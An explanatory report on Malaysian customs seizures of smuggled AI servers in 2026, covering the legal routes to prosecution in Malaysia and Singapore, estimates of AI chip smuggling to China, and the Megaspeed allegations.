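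The next table divides the value of a whole server by the number of AI chips it might contain.

| AI chips per server | June, value per chip | October, value per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RM735,000 | RM1,650,000 |
| 4 | RM184,000 | RM413,000 |
| 8 | RM92,000 | RM206,000 |

If the servers in both shipments had eight chips each, the October chips were probably a newer or stronger model. But if the June servers had four each and the October servers had eight, the value per chip was RM184,000 in June and RM206,000 in October, close enough that both shipments could have contained the same chip.

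The comparison is even less reliable because servers with identical AI chips can differ a lot in their ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards, all of which add to the price. Officials also have not said whether the machines were new or used.

Customs officials also haven't explained how they valued the goods. An invoice is unreliable when the sender has lied about the goods. Officials may have asked a dealer for the market price, or found out what the buyer had agreed to pay. A buyer who can't get the chips legally might pay well above the normal price, so an older server could be valued as highly as a newer one.

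Knowing which chips the servers contained would help explain why anyone took the risk. If the servers were going to China, H200s might point to a buyer without US approval or Chinese consent, while Blackwell chips would suggest that someone wanted hardware the US would not license for China at all. The higher value in October fits Blackwell servers, but it also fits H200 servers with expensive memory or a smuggler's mark-up.

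### What officials have not disclosed

By early December, officials do not appear to have made public any of these facts about the October shipment:

- the manufacturer and model of the chips, and how many there were
- the country the servers came from, and who sent them
- the country they were going to
- the buyer, and what the buyer wanted them for
- the name of the Malaysian company
- what prompted the inspection

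Without knowing the model, nobody outside the investigation can check the servers against the thresholds in the Directive, as Popular AI points out. Officials have also not confirmed that the chips were American. Nvidia is the obvious guess, because it sells most of the world's AI chips and a smuggler would have much less reason to hide a Chinese chip.

The reports say only that officers found the servers during an inspection. Business Today says that a team "raided" the zone in June, which suggests officers knew what they were looking for, but the word may be the journalist's own. Officers could also have found the servers while looking for something else. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reports that on 10 June, five days after the first seizure, officers in the same zone found 4,760 vape cartridges, believed to contain methamphetamine, hidden inside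 computer casings. Customs therefore has reasons unrelated to AI to open boxes of computer equipment.

Aspalila said she could not give more details because the investigation was continuing. This is a normal reason, since naming the buyer could warn others involved. But Zulkifli gave the same reason in June, and customs still does not seem to have named the countries in that case. Naming a destination might also cause diplomatic trouble, particularly if it was one of Malaysia's main trading partners.

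#### Were the servers going to China?

It is reasonable to suspect that the cargo was bound for China, but customs has not said so. The news reports mention China to explain why Malaysia has the permit rule, and a reader could easily mistake that for a statement about the cargo.

The best argument that the servers were going to China is that few other buyers in Asia had a reason to smuggle them. At the time, a company in Thailand or India generally needed no US licence unless it was Chinese-owned, so it would have gained little by paying a smuggler to bring the servers through Kuala Lumpur under a false description. A company in China could get most of these chips only by smuggling.

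The known facts also fit other destinations and motives. A Chinese-owned data centre elsewhere in Asia also needed a US licence, so it had a similar motive. Iran is in Asia too, and has been under much broader American sanctions for decades. Somebody might also have disguised the servers to avoid import taxes, a common reason for lying on a customs form.

Naming the "other Asian country" might not reveal where the servers would end up, because it could have been another stopover where they would again be put on a new flight with new paperwork. Investigators would need to find out who was paying for the servers and where that buyer planned to install them.

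### Arrests and charges

Customs had detained one person in the June case by the time it announced the seizure. The Star first reported that the person was detained to help with the investigation, and the next day it called the person a suspect. Neither report mentions a charge. In the October case, customs had made no arrests by 28 October, according to Popular AI.

No charges had been reported in either case by early December 2026, six months after the first seizure and seven weeks after the second. A minor charge could have gone unreported, but a prosecution over RM50 million of AI chips would probably have made the news. It is also unclear whether the person detained in June is still in custody.

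Several official steps in November concerned other allegations. The review of re-exported chips followed allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The review also covers chips that only passed through Malaysia, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026), so it is broad enough to include cargo like the seized servers.

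Officials have not publicly connected Megaspeed with the airport seizures. Teoh reports that when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was asked on 13 November about Nvidia chips leaving Malaysia through the company, he replied that there had "not been any indication of that". He could hardly have said this if customs had told him that the servers seized in June or October came from Megaspeed, but investigators may not have traced the servers yet.

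Singapore also charged another executive in November over suspicious purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That is about nine times as many as Malaysian customs seized in June and October combined. Nobody has reported a link between the Singapore charge and the two airport cases.

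## How do the authorities find and prosecute violations?

Malaysian customs officers can open and seize servers in the airport's free zone without a warrant, and the government can keep the servers even if no court convicts anyone. Convicting the people behind a shipment is much harder. There appears to be no published report of a conviction under the Strategic Trade Act, for AI chips or anything else.

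Officers can use three laws. Malaysia's 2010 bill sets out the enforcement powers in the Strategic Trade Act. The *Customs Act 1967* (cited here in its January 2020 version) covers declarations and smuggling. The Free Zones Act 1990 governs areas like the airport's Free Commercial Zone, where Parliament widened officers' powers through the *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2019* and the *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2020*.

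| Step | Who acts | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The shipper or its agent | Free Zones Act, s. 8A; Customs Act, Part IVA |
| Choosing cargo to inspect | Customs, sometimes with MITI | Strategic Trade Act, s. 28 |
| Opening the crates | A senior customs officer | Free Zones Act, s. 20A; Strategic Trade Act, s. 31 |
| Identifying the chips | Customs, with technical help | Customs Act, ss. 120–121 |
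| Seizure | Customs, police or another authorised agency | Strategic Trade Act, ss. 28 and 30; Customs Act, s. 114 |
| Investigation | The same agencies | Strategic Trade Act, ss. 29–39; Free Zones Act, s. 17A |
| Decision to charge | The Public Prosecutor | Strategic Trade Act, s. 48 |
| Trial | A magistrate, for Customs Act offences | Customs Act, s. 118 |
| Forfeiture | A court, or nobody if the owner makes no claim | Strategic Trade Act, s. 43; Customs Act, ss. 127–128 |

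### From the declaration to the open crate

Anyone seeking approval to move goods in a free zone must give officials a "full and true account" of the goods, including their description, quantity, value and country of origin. A forwarder who has never seen the goods often fills in the form, copying the description from the sender's invoice.

Customs cannot open every crate, and it has not explained how it chooses which ones to inspect. It needs little or no reason to search in a free zone, where senior officers may enter any warehouse at any time, order people to open containers, and use force if somebody refuses. The Customs Act also allows scanners and tracking devices. Under the 2010 bill, officers can recall an aircraft that has already left Malaysia.

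MITI is also involved through its Strategic Trade Secretariat, which leads the audit and interdiction teams, according to the Secretariat's 2020 presentation *Updates on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Control*.

Tip-offs probably matter a lot when a shipment's label is false. The public may never learn whether somebody tipped off customs in October, because an officer who reveals an informer's name, or what the informer said, can go to prison for up to seven years.

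Customs officers must also keep import and export documents confidential, which may be one reason they have named neither the companies nor the countries involved in the seizures. It can't be the whole reason, since the head of the department can authorise disclosure.

### Identifying the chips

An officer who opens a crate can see that it holds a server, but prosecutors in a section 12 case must prove that the chips inside exceed the thresholds in the Directive.

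The Customs Act makes it fairly easy to prove what a shipment contains. Officers need to open only 5 per cent of the packages, and the court presumes that the rest contain the same thing. If each server in the October shipment had its own crate, officers would have needed to open only two. A registered engineer can then certify what the goods are, and the court accepts the certificate unless the defendant insists on questioning the engineer.

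The 2010 bill has no such shortcuts for unlisted goods like AI chips. According to Baker McKenzie, MITI proposed in January 2025 to recognise some technical officers as "Strategic Trade Experts", who could testify from documents without testing the goods. This would suit AI chips because the thresholds depend on the manufacturer's specifications. It is unclear whether Parliament has passed the proposal.

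### Finding the people behind a shipment

Investigators can demand passwords, copy company records and arrest suspects without a warrant. With the Public Prosecutor's approval, they can also intercept calls and messages. A witness may refuse to give an incriminating answer when questioned under the Customs Act, but not under the Strategic Trade Act.

Businesses in a free zone must keep their import and export records for seven years. If one syndicate was behind several shipments, its earlier paperwork should still exist, including any from before the permit rule began. Investigators may also be able to trace the servers by their serial numbers, because manufacturers can often look up the first buyer.

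Under the Customs Act, a magistrate can authorise officers to hold a suspect without charge for up to 15 days in total. The person customs detained over the June shipment has therefore almost certainly been released or charged, unless officers used another law.

The organisers, the sender and the buyer may well be abroad. The Strategic Trade Act legally applies to them, but Malaysian officers cannot arrest them there. Malaysian customs may share its trade records with a foreign authority only under an agreement, and only if that authority undertakes not to use them as evidence. American investigators could use such records to work out a smuggling route, but they would need another channel, such as a formal request for legal assistance, to use the documents in court.

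A Malaysian company is easier to prosecute. If it commits an offence under the Act, the law also treats its directors and managers as guilty unless they prove they did not know about the offence and took proper care to prevent it.

The Public Prosecutor must consent in writing to every prosecution under the Strategic Trade Act, so customs can't bring a section 12 case on its own authority.

### Why a false description is easier to prosecute

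A prosecutor who relies on section 12 may have to prove that the shipper suspected a link to weapons. The prosecutor could avoid this by bringing a charge over the false label instead.

Section 133 of the Customs Act makes it an offence to sign a required declaration that is "untrue or incorrect in any particular". The offence covers any goods, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the shipment needed a permit or that the chips exceeded any threshold. The buyer's plans are also irrelevant. Neither an honest mistake nor a failure to understand the form is a defence. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, a fine of RM500,000, or both.

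In the October case, the prosecutor could compare the description on the form with the 30 finished servers. Few courts would accept that description as correct for a complete computer, though a defence lawyer might argue that it was only vague.

Section 133 may not apply at this location, however. The Customs Act treats a free zone as outside the main customs area and applies only some of its parts there, including those on transit, transhipment and cargo manifests, but not the part that contains section 133. A prosecutor could reply that section 133 covers any document the Act requires, and that the Act requires transhipment documents in free zones too. This argument seems good, though the wording does not settle the point. If it fails, prosecutors could fall back on the duty to give a full and true account under the Free Zones Act.

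Another drawback is that the charge is easiest to bring against whoever signed the form. A forwarder who trusted the sender's invoice could be convicted while the person who invented the description avoids prosecution. Section 133 also covers anyone who causes a document to be falsified, but investigators would first have to find that person.

The Customs Act also has smuggling offences, with fines based on the value of the goods. The next table shows how the main charges would apply to the October cargo, using the customs valuation of RM49.5 million.

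| Charge | What the prosecutor must show | Penalty on a first conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notify (Strategic Trade Act, s. 12) | Chips above the thresholds, no notice, and perhaps a suspected weapons link | Up to 10 years in prison and RM10 million for a person, or RM20 million for a company |
| False declaration (Customs Act, s. 133) | An incorrect document | Up to 7 years in prison and RM500,000 |
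| Exporting "uncustomed" goods (Customs Act, s. 135) | A breach of the Customs Act involving the goods | A fine of up to RM99 million |
| Exporting "prohibited" goods (Customs Act, s. 135) | A law that bans the export, at least without a permit | A fine of RM495 million to RM990 million, up to 5 years in prison, or both |

"Uncustomed" goods are any goods involved in a breach of the Customs Act. On a literal reading of that definition, a false declaration makes the servers uncustomed, so exporting them is a further offence whether or not they needed a permit. The uncertainty about free zones affects this charge too.

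The charge in the last row depends on the disputed meaning of section 12. The servers were probably prohibited goods if every shipment needs a permit, but may not have been if only suspicious shipments do. Listing the chips would make this charge much less open to challenge. The false label would also help the prosecutor, because for the offence of knowingly evading an export ban, the court presumes that an accused who made a false declaration meant to evade the ban, unless they prove otherwise.

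A fine of half a billion ringgit would do little to deter a shell company with no assets, so prison for an individual may be the more serious threat. Prosecutors can combine charges under different laws, but nobody can be punished twice for the same offence.

### Keeping the servers without a conviction

The government can take the servers permanently without a trial. Under the 2010 bill, if there is no prosecution, seized goods are forfeited one calendar month after seizure unless somebody claims them in writing. For the servers seized in October, that month ended in mid-November. The Customs Act has a similar rule, with a period of 30 days from the notice of seizure.

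Customs still had at least some of the June servers three weeks after seizing them. A photograph in The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) shows a pallet of them that officers displayed to journalists at the time. Officials do not appear to have announced whether anyone has claimed either shipment.

A smuggler may choose to abandon the seized servers, worth RM49.5 million, because anyone who claims them has to identify himself and face a court hearing about whether they were part of an offence. If the case falls under the Customs Act, he also has to prove that the export was lawful.

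After consulting the Public Prosecutor, the Controller can order the disposal of seized goods before a trial. Officers make an inventory and take photographs, which the court must accept in place of the goods. This is sensible for AI servers because they lose value quickly.

An out-of-court settlement could produce a much worse result for the government. If the finance minister has made false declarations eligible for settlement, customs could drop such a case in return for a payment of at most RM250,000, half the maximum fine. The Customs Act would then require officers to release the servers, unless they were prohibited goods. The owner might recover the whole shipment for about half a per cent of its value. Prosecutors would presumably foresee this and withhold their consent, but the risk is a reason not to treat a false-declaration charge as a full substitute for one under section 12.

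### The record so far

No charges have been reported over the airport seizures. There are also no known prosecutions under the Strategic Trade Act over AI chips or any other goods, although the Act has been in force since 2011.

By the end of 2019, MITI had approved 22,350 permit applications under the Act, registered 603 companies and evaluated 143 companies for compliance, according to the Secretariat's 2020 presentation. The presentation also counts training events but gives no figure for prosecutions.

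The true number of convictions may be above zero, because a minor case could have gone through a lower court without press coverage. Officials may also have settled some cases out of court. The offences they can settle include giving false information under the Act, according to Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat in *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022).

The original minimum fines may have discouraged prosecutions. Before settlements were possible, MITI's only formal option was to refer a breach to the Attorney General's Chambers, according to Conventus Law. Officials who thought the fines excessive may have preferred to give a warning.

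Prosecutors seem to have little or no courtroom experience with the Act, and a trial over the seized servers could be the first in which a court interprets section 12.

### What the authorities cannot see

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so it has no complete record of who owns the chips in the country, and officers cannot easily notice when some disappear.

Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules when "we don't even know who are importing these chips". CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that officials lacked proper records of chip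 customers. The News International mentions no American reply.

Johari's remark is surprising if taken literally, since importers have to file customs declarations, but those declarations do not amount to a register of AI chips. The standard customs codes group computers by general type, so a server with eight H200s can look much like one that runs a company's email. The importer may also be a dealer who resells the server a week later. Goods that stay in a free zone never formally enter the country for customs duty purposes.

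An American list would help, but it would probably have gaps too. Until 19 November, most sales to Malaysian buyers needed no US licence, so there were no licence applications for those sales to compile a list from. Many AI servers also come from factories in Asia and never pass through an American port. Nvidia and the server manufacturers may know better than the US government where their products went, although they can lose track of a server once it is resold.

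Malaysia could collect much of this information itself. Under section 51 of the 2010 bill, the Controller can order anyone who seems to have information relevant to enforcing the Act to hand it over, and anyone who refuses can be fined RM1 million or jailed for two years. The Controller could send such an order to a chip distributor or a data centre. The government could also require import licences, since section 31 of the Customs Act allows the finance minister to restrict imports, including those into free zones.

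Either step would burden the data centre companies that MITI is trying to attract, which may be why Johari asked Washington first. With a register, officers could visit a data centre and check whether its registered servers were still there, though a register would not stop smuggling on its own. It also would not have revealed the October shipment, because it would not list servers that are only transferred between planes at the airport.

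### How Singapore prosecutes the same trade

Singapore's prosecutors have relied on fraud charges, as in the 2025 server case that Mondaq's *Navigating the Nvidia Chip Scandal* discusses.

This kind of charge does not depend on export control law. The alleged crime is complete once a buyer deceives the supplier about where the servers will go, so police do not have to intercept the shipment and prosecutors do not have to prove that it required a permit. Prosecutors do need a supplier who can show what the buyer promised. Malaysian customs holds 102 seized servers, but nobody has been publicly charged. Malaysia also has a law against cheating, and its prosecutors could try the same approach if they learn who bought the servers and what the buyer told the seller.

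Like Malaysia's export control law, Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* covers goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction, and it has led to convictions. The Star (2023) reported that two men from a Singapore company admitted their part in selling a seabed-mapping sonar that ended up with a survey centre run by Myanmar's navy. Each man pleaded guilty to one charge of cheating and one under the Act, and the company pleaded guilty to two charges under the Act.

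The rules for free zones also differ. Singapore's 2023 bill on free trade zones provides for licensing the companies that operate them, and customs can make helping its officers a condition of the licence. An operator that refused would risk its whole business. In Malaysia, the penalty for keeping a senior customs officer out of a free-zone warehouse is a fine of up to RM100,000, three years in prison, or both.

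## How much may pass through undetected?

The two shipments that customs seized in June and October 2026 were worth about RM102 million together. They were probably a small part of the AI hardware that smugglers moved through Malaysia that year, but nobody knows how small. The best estimate of smuggling to China is a range whose high end is more than five times its low end. It covers smuggling only up to the end of 2025 and includes every route, not only the one through Malaysia.

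### Estimates of the whole trade

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two.) The researchers are 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies in that range. Their median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

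Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first method looks at the point where chips leave the legal market. The researchers collected 12 alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The resulting estimate has a median of about 530,000.

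The second method starts with dealers in China, who sell smuggled chips fairly openly. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers (between 20 and 200 in 2025) by the likely sales of each, generally between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips. Because every input is uncertain, they ran both calculations many times with randomly drawn values, then blended the results.

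The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, and bases it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 800,000. The total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 250,000 at 80 per cent.

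Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the known total. One is a US prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, which denies smuggling. If Megaspeed's missing chips were never in China, the known total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000.

The two methods are not fully independent, since both probably include some of the same chips, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The blended range starts at 290,000, above the lower end of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Blending makes the estimate look more precise, but some of that precision may not be real because the evidence overlaps.

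Two earlier estimates were lower. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI got a higher figure mainly because it assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) covered only 2024. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Its central estimate for that year was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

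If all 102 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport held eight B200s each, the seizure comprised 816 chips, or about 1,900 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 250 times as much. But most of the chips in that estimate may never have passed through Malaysia.

### What trade statistics can show

Chinese import records might distinguish chips shipped through Malaysia from those sent by other routes. A smuggler has to lie to Malaysian customs but has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is not illegal in China.

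In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is $3.2 billion, or about RM13 billion. False labels like the one on the October shipment would produce such a gap, because Malaysia would record the goods as components and China would record them as servers.

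Part of the gap could have innocent explanations. Countries commonly record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by where the seller says they are going. If a factory in Malaysia ships ordinary servers to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. Trade statistics also usually leave out goods that only change planes in a country. Recording imports by where they were made could also hide smuggling, since a server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Kuala Lumpur might appear in China's records as Taiwanese.

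Still, $3.2 billion is a large gap to explain. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Supermicro case, it would buy roughly 100,000 chips with their servers, or about a fifth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate for the same two years. This suggests that Malaysia could have been a major route without being the main one. But about three-quarters of the period came before the permit rule, so the gap is better evidence of why Malaysia needed a rule than of how the rule has worked.

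Figures for servers entering Malaysia are less useful. Tom's Hardware reported in *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* that the country imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors from Taiwan in the first four months of that year, more than in all of 2024. Some buyers may have been planning to send them to China. Others were filling data centres in Johor, or hurrying to buy before the US import cap due to start in May. In an earlier article, Tom's Hardware pointed out that the trade codes cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

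Even perfect import figures would not show how many chips had left Malaysia illegally. Officials would still have to subtract the chips that remain in the country and those exported with permission. MITI publishes no permit figures, and Malaysia has no register of AI chips.

Researchers have also looked for individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The cargo seized in October was worth almost as much. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so it would have missed any cargo labelled "electronic components", and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. An earlier search by the investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) found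 six shipments to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia, worth $642,060.

### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

Court cases give better evidence about particular routes, because prosecutors have to describe what happened to specific goods. But most of the cases that name Malaysia are small. The next table lists two of these small cases and three larger ones. The quantities for the first four come from Epoch AI.

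| Case | Hardware | Malaysia's alleged part | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore received shipments | Prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | The route went through Malaysia and Thailand | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Supermicro employees, US | About 80,000 chips, worth $2.5 billion | None known | Prosecutors charged a co-founder and others in March 2026 |
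| Server fraud, Singapore | About 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million | Suppliers' servers went on to Malaysia | Charges from February 2025 |
| Server purchases, Singapore | 917 servers | None established | Prosecutors charged an executive in November 2026 |

The two American cases that name Malaysia together involve about 2,000 chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that four federal cases since 2025 share a method that relies on shell companies and false paperwork. This method resembles what Malaysian customs described at the airport, but it is a common way to smuggle almost anything.

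The Supermicro case is far larger and seems to have centred on Thailand. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that a Bangkok company called OBON received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, although Epoch AI reads other passages as meaning at least half of the total did. The number of chips on the Chinese market is therefore not a reliable measure of how many Malaysia fails to stop, since buyers in China can also get them through Thailand.

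The quantities for the Singapore fraud case combine two of Epoch AI's entries, whose values add up to the US$390 million prosecutors cited in court. One entry is for Aperia, a cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty, as Grunewald notes. Nobody has publicly established where those servers went after Malaysia.

The charge over 917 servers is even less certain evidence about Malaysia, because the servers' route is not known. Tom's Hardware reports that the accused is a Chinese national. The case came in the same week as Malaysia's review of re-exports, but without a known route it does not belong in a count of smuggling through Malaysia.

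### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

The largest allegation involving Malaysia is that some of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware went to China, but it has not led to a court finding. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, put them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting out the chips was generally legal. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was a tenant in data centres in Malaysia.

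According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told journalists they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

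Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not give a number. If it had found 95 per cent of the 136,000, for example, 6,800 would still be missing, more than eight times as many as the seized servers could have held at eight chips each.

The 50,000 figure is the number of chips that Nvidia could not find in one audit. Nobody has shown that this many are in China. The figure is also not specific to Malaysia, because Megaspeed's chips were spread over several countries and it also had an Indonesian subsidiary that imported Nvidia hardware.

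Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. On 12 November 2026 it said it had cooperated with American inspections and had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be useful if it listed serial numbers and locations, particularly if outsiders could check a sample, but simply stating that every chip was present would add little to what Nvidia has already said.

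Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed over possible export control violations. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the US blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, in late November 2026. US officials can blacklist a company if they are concerned that chips could reach the wrong users, even without proof that they did.

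#### What Malaysia said and did

Malaysia's account changed within days. On 10 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", according to Teoh.

Three days later, MITI said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that any visits to the data centres had been routine monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). It also said it was checking with Customs whether the companies had re-exported any of the chips they imported. The ministry warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies, which suggests that somebody had been presenting the visits as official approval.

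By 18 November, Malaysia was investigating the alleged re-exports, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The investigation soon extended to chips that had only passed through the country.

The police may have started investigating much earlier. Alhadjri and Zain link to a Malaysiakini report in which the minister Saifuddin says a police inquiry into alleged Nvidia chip diversion began in April 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Johari's statement, unless the police were looking at other companies or Johari was speaking only for his own ministry. Singapore had asked Malaysia for help with its server fraud case a month earlier, and the inquiry may have begun with that request. The police do not appear to have announced any result.

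Each government also seemed to have little information from the others. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the US. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in their 2025 investigation.

MITI's review could find that chips went to China without finding a breach of the permit rule, depending on when they were shipped. Speedmatrix needed no permit to import its servers, and the Directive did not exist before 14 July 2025. Megaspeed presumably bought much of its hardware before then, since Nvidia stopped selling to it in June. If Megaspeed sent servers abroad in 2024, officials would have to show that it made a false customs declaration or rely on the general wording of section 12.

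### A rack in Shanghai and an advert for Russia

The best public evidence of a leak after the permit rule began concerns a single machine. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, was installed at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Gigabyte then matched the serial numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the hardware had reached China.

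If the system arrived in Malaysia and then left for Shanghai, it did so after July 2025. MITI is unlikely to have issued a permit, because the US does not license Blackwell chips for China. No officer seems to have stopped the system, even though a rack of that kind weighs more than a tonne.

The evidence has gaps. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents, and documents can be wrong about where a machine is. Companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to secure financing, much of it registered at the same site, and a borrower might have a motive to list equipment it does not have there. Somebody could also have redirected the rack before it reached Malaysia. Gigabyte believes it made other, smaller shipments to the same customer, and an obvious next step would be to check where those are now.

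On 12 October 2026, three days before the airport seizure, the Chinese dealer Runli Tech advertised 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips on Telegram. It said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. If each was worth as much as a server in the October cargo, the 80 would be worth RM132 million, more than the June and October seizures combined.

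Dealers sometimes offer goods they have not yet bought, so an advert does not prove that a shipment took place. WireScreen found trade records of earlier semiconductor and server shipments from Runli Tech to Russian companies, which make the offer more believable but do not show that these 80 servers existed. Nobody has reported a connection between the offer and the 30 servers that customs seized.

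### Why seizures do not give a detection rate

Malaysian customs knows the value of the goods it seizes, but not what share of all smuggled goods that represents, because nobody knows the total value of what smugglers try to move.

The value of seized goods doesn't show what share of smuggling officers stopped. If they seized RM100 million of AI servers in a year, that would be a tenth of the total if smugglers had tried to move RM1 billion worth, but only a hundredth if they had tried to move RM10 billion worth.

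The trade gap that Juniewicz found gives a rough idea of where Malaysia might be on this scale. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to about RM6.5 billion a year. Seizures of RM102 million would be about 1.6 per cent of that. But smuggling may have risen or fallen since 2025, and part of the gap may not be smuggling. If a tenth of the gap was smuggling and the flow has not changed, the share would be about 16 per cent.

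Epoch AI's 25 per cent figure is also unsuitable here because it covers smuggling that becomes known at any time, including years later through an indictment or a newspaper investigation. Stopping a shipment in transit is harder than discovering it later. When investigators catch a regular smuggler, they may find dozens of earlier shipments that they can no longer seize.

Both known seizures also involved cargo passing through the airport's free zone. The allegations about Megaspeed and the Gigabyte rack, however, concern hardware that companies bought for use in Malaysia. Customs could become very good at finding servers in transit and still miss servers that leave a data centre by truck and then by ship.

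### Better enforcement or more smuggling?

A rise in seizures is just as hard to interpret. Customs does not seem to have announced any AI chip seizures in 2025, and in 2026 it announced two large ones. In this invented example, seizures double from one year to the next for three different reasons:

| | Smugglers try to move | Customs seizes | Share seized | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | RM1 billion | RM50 million | 5% | RM950 million |
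| Year 2, better enforcement | RM1 billion | RM100 million | 10% | RM900 million |
| Year 2, more smuggling | RM2 billion | RM100 million | 5% | RM1.9 billion |
| Year 2, more smuggling and worse enforcement | RM4 billion | RM100 million | 2.5% | RM3.9 billion |

In the last row, customs could announce a record year while four times as much hardware got through. With so few cases, chance also affects the total. If officers had not opened the October crates, the known total for the year would have been about half as large, even with the same amount of smuggling and the same quality of enforcement.

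Random inspections would help most in estimating how much passes through undetected. Officers normally open crates that look suspicious or that they have been tipped off about, so the share of opened crates that contain servers is a poor guide to the rest. Random selection avoids this problem. Suppose the airport handles 100,000 consignments of computer and electronic parts a year, and officers open 1,000 chosen at random. If two contain undeclared AI servers, the best estimate for the whole year is 200 such consignments.

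The sample would have to be large, though, because even 1,000 random inspections that found nothing would not rule out a very large trade. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of inspections. That would be 300 consignments a year, worth almost RM15 billion at the value of the October cargo.

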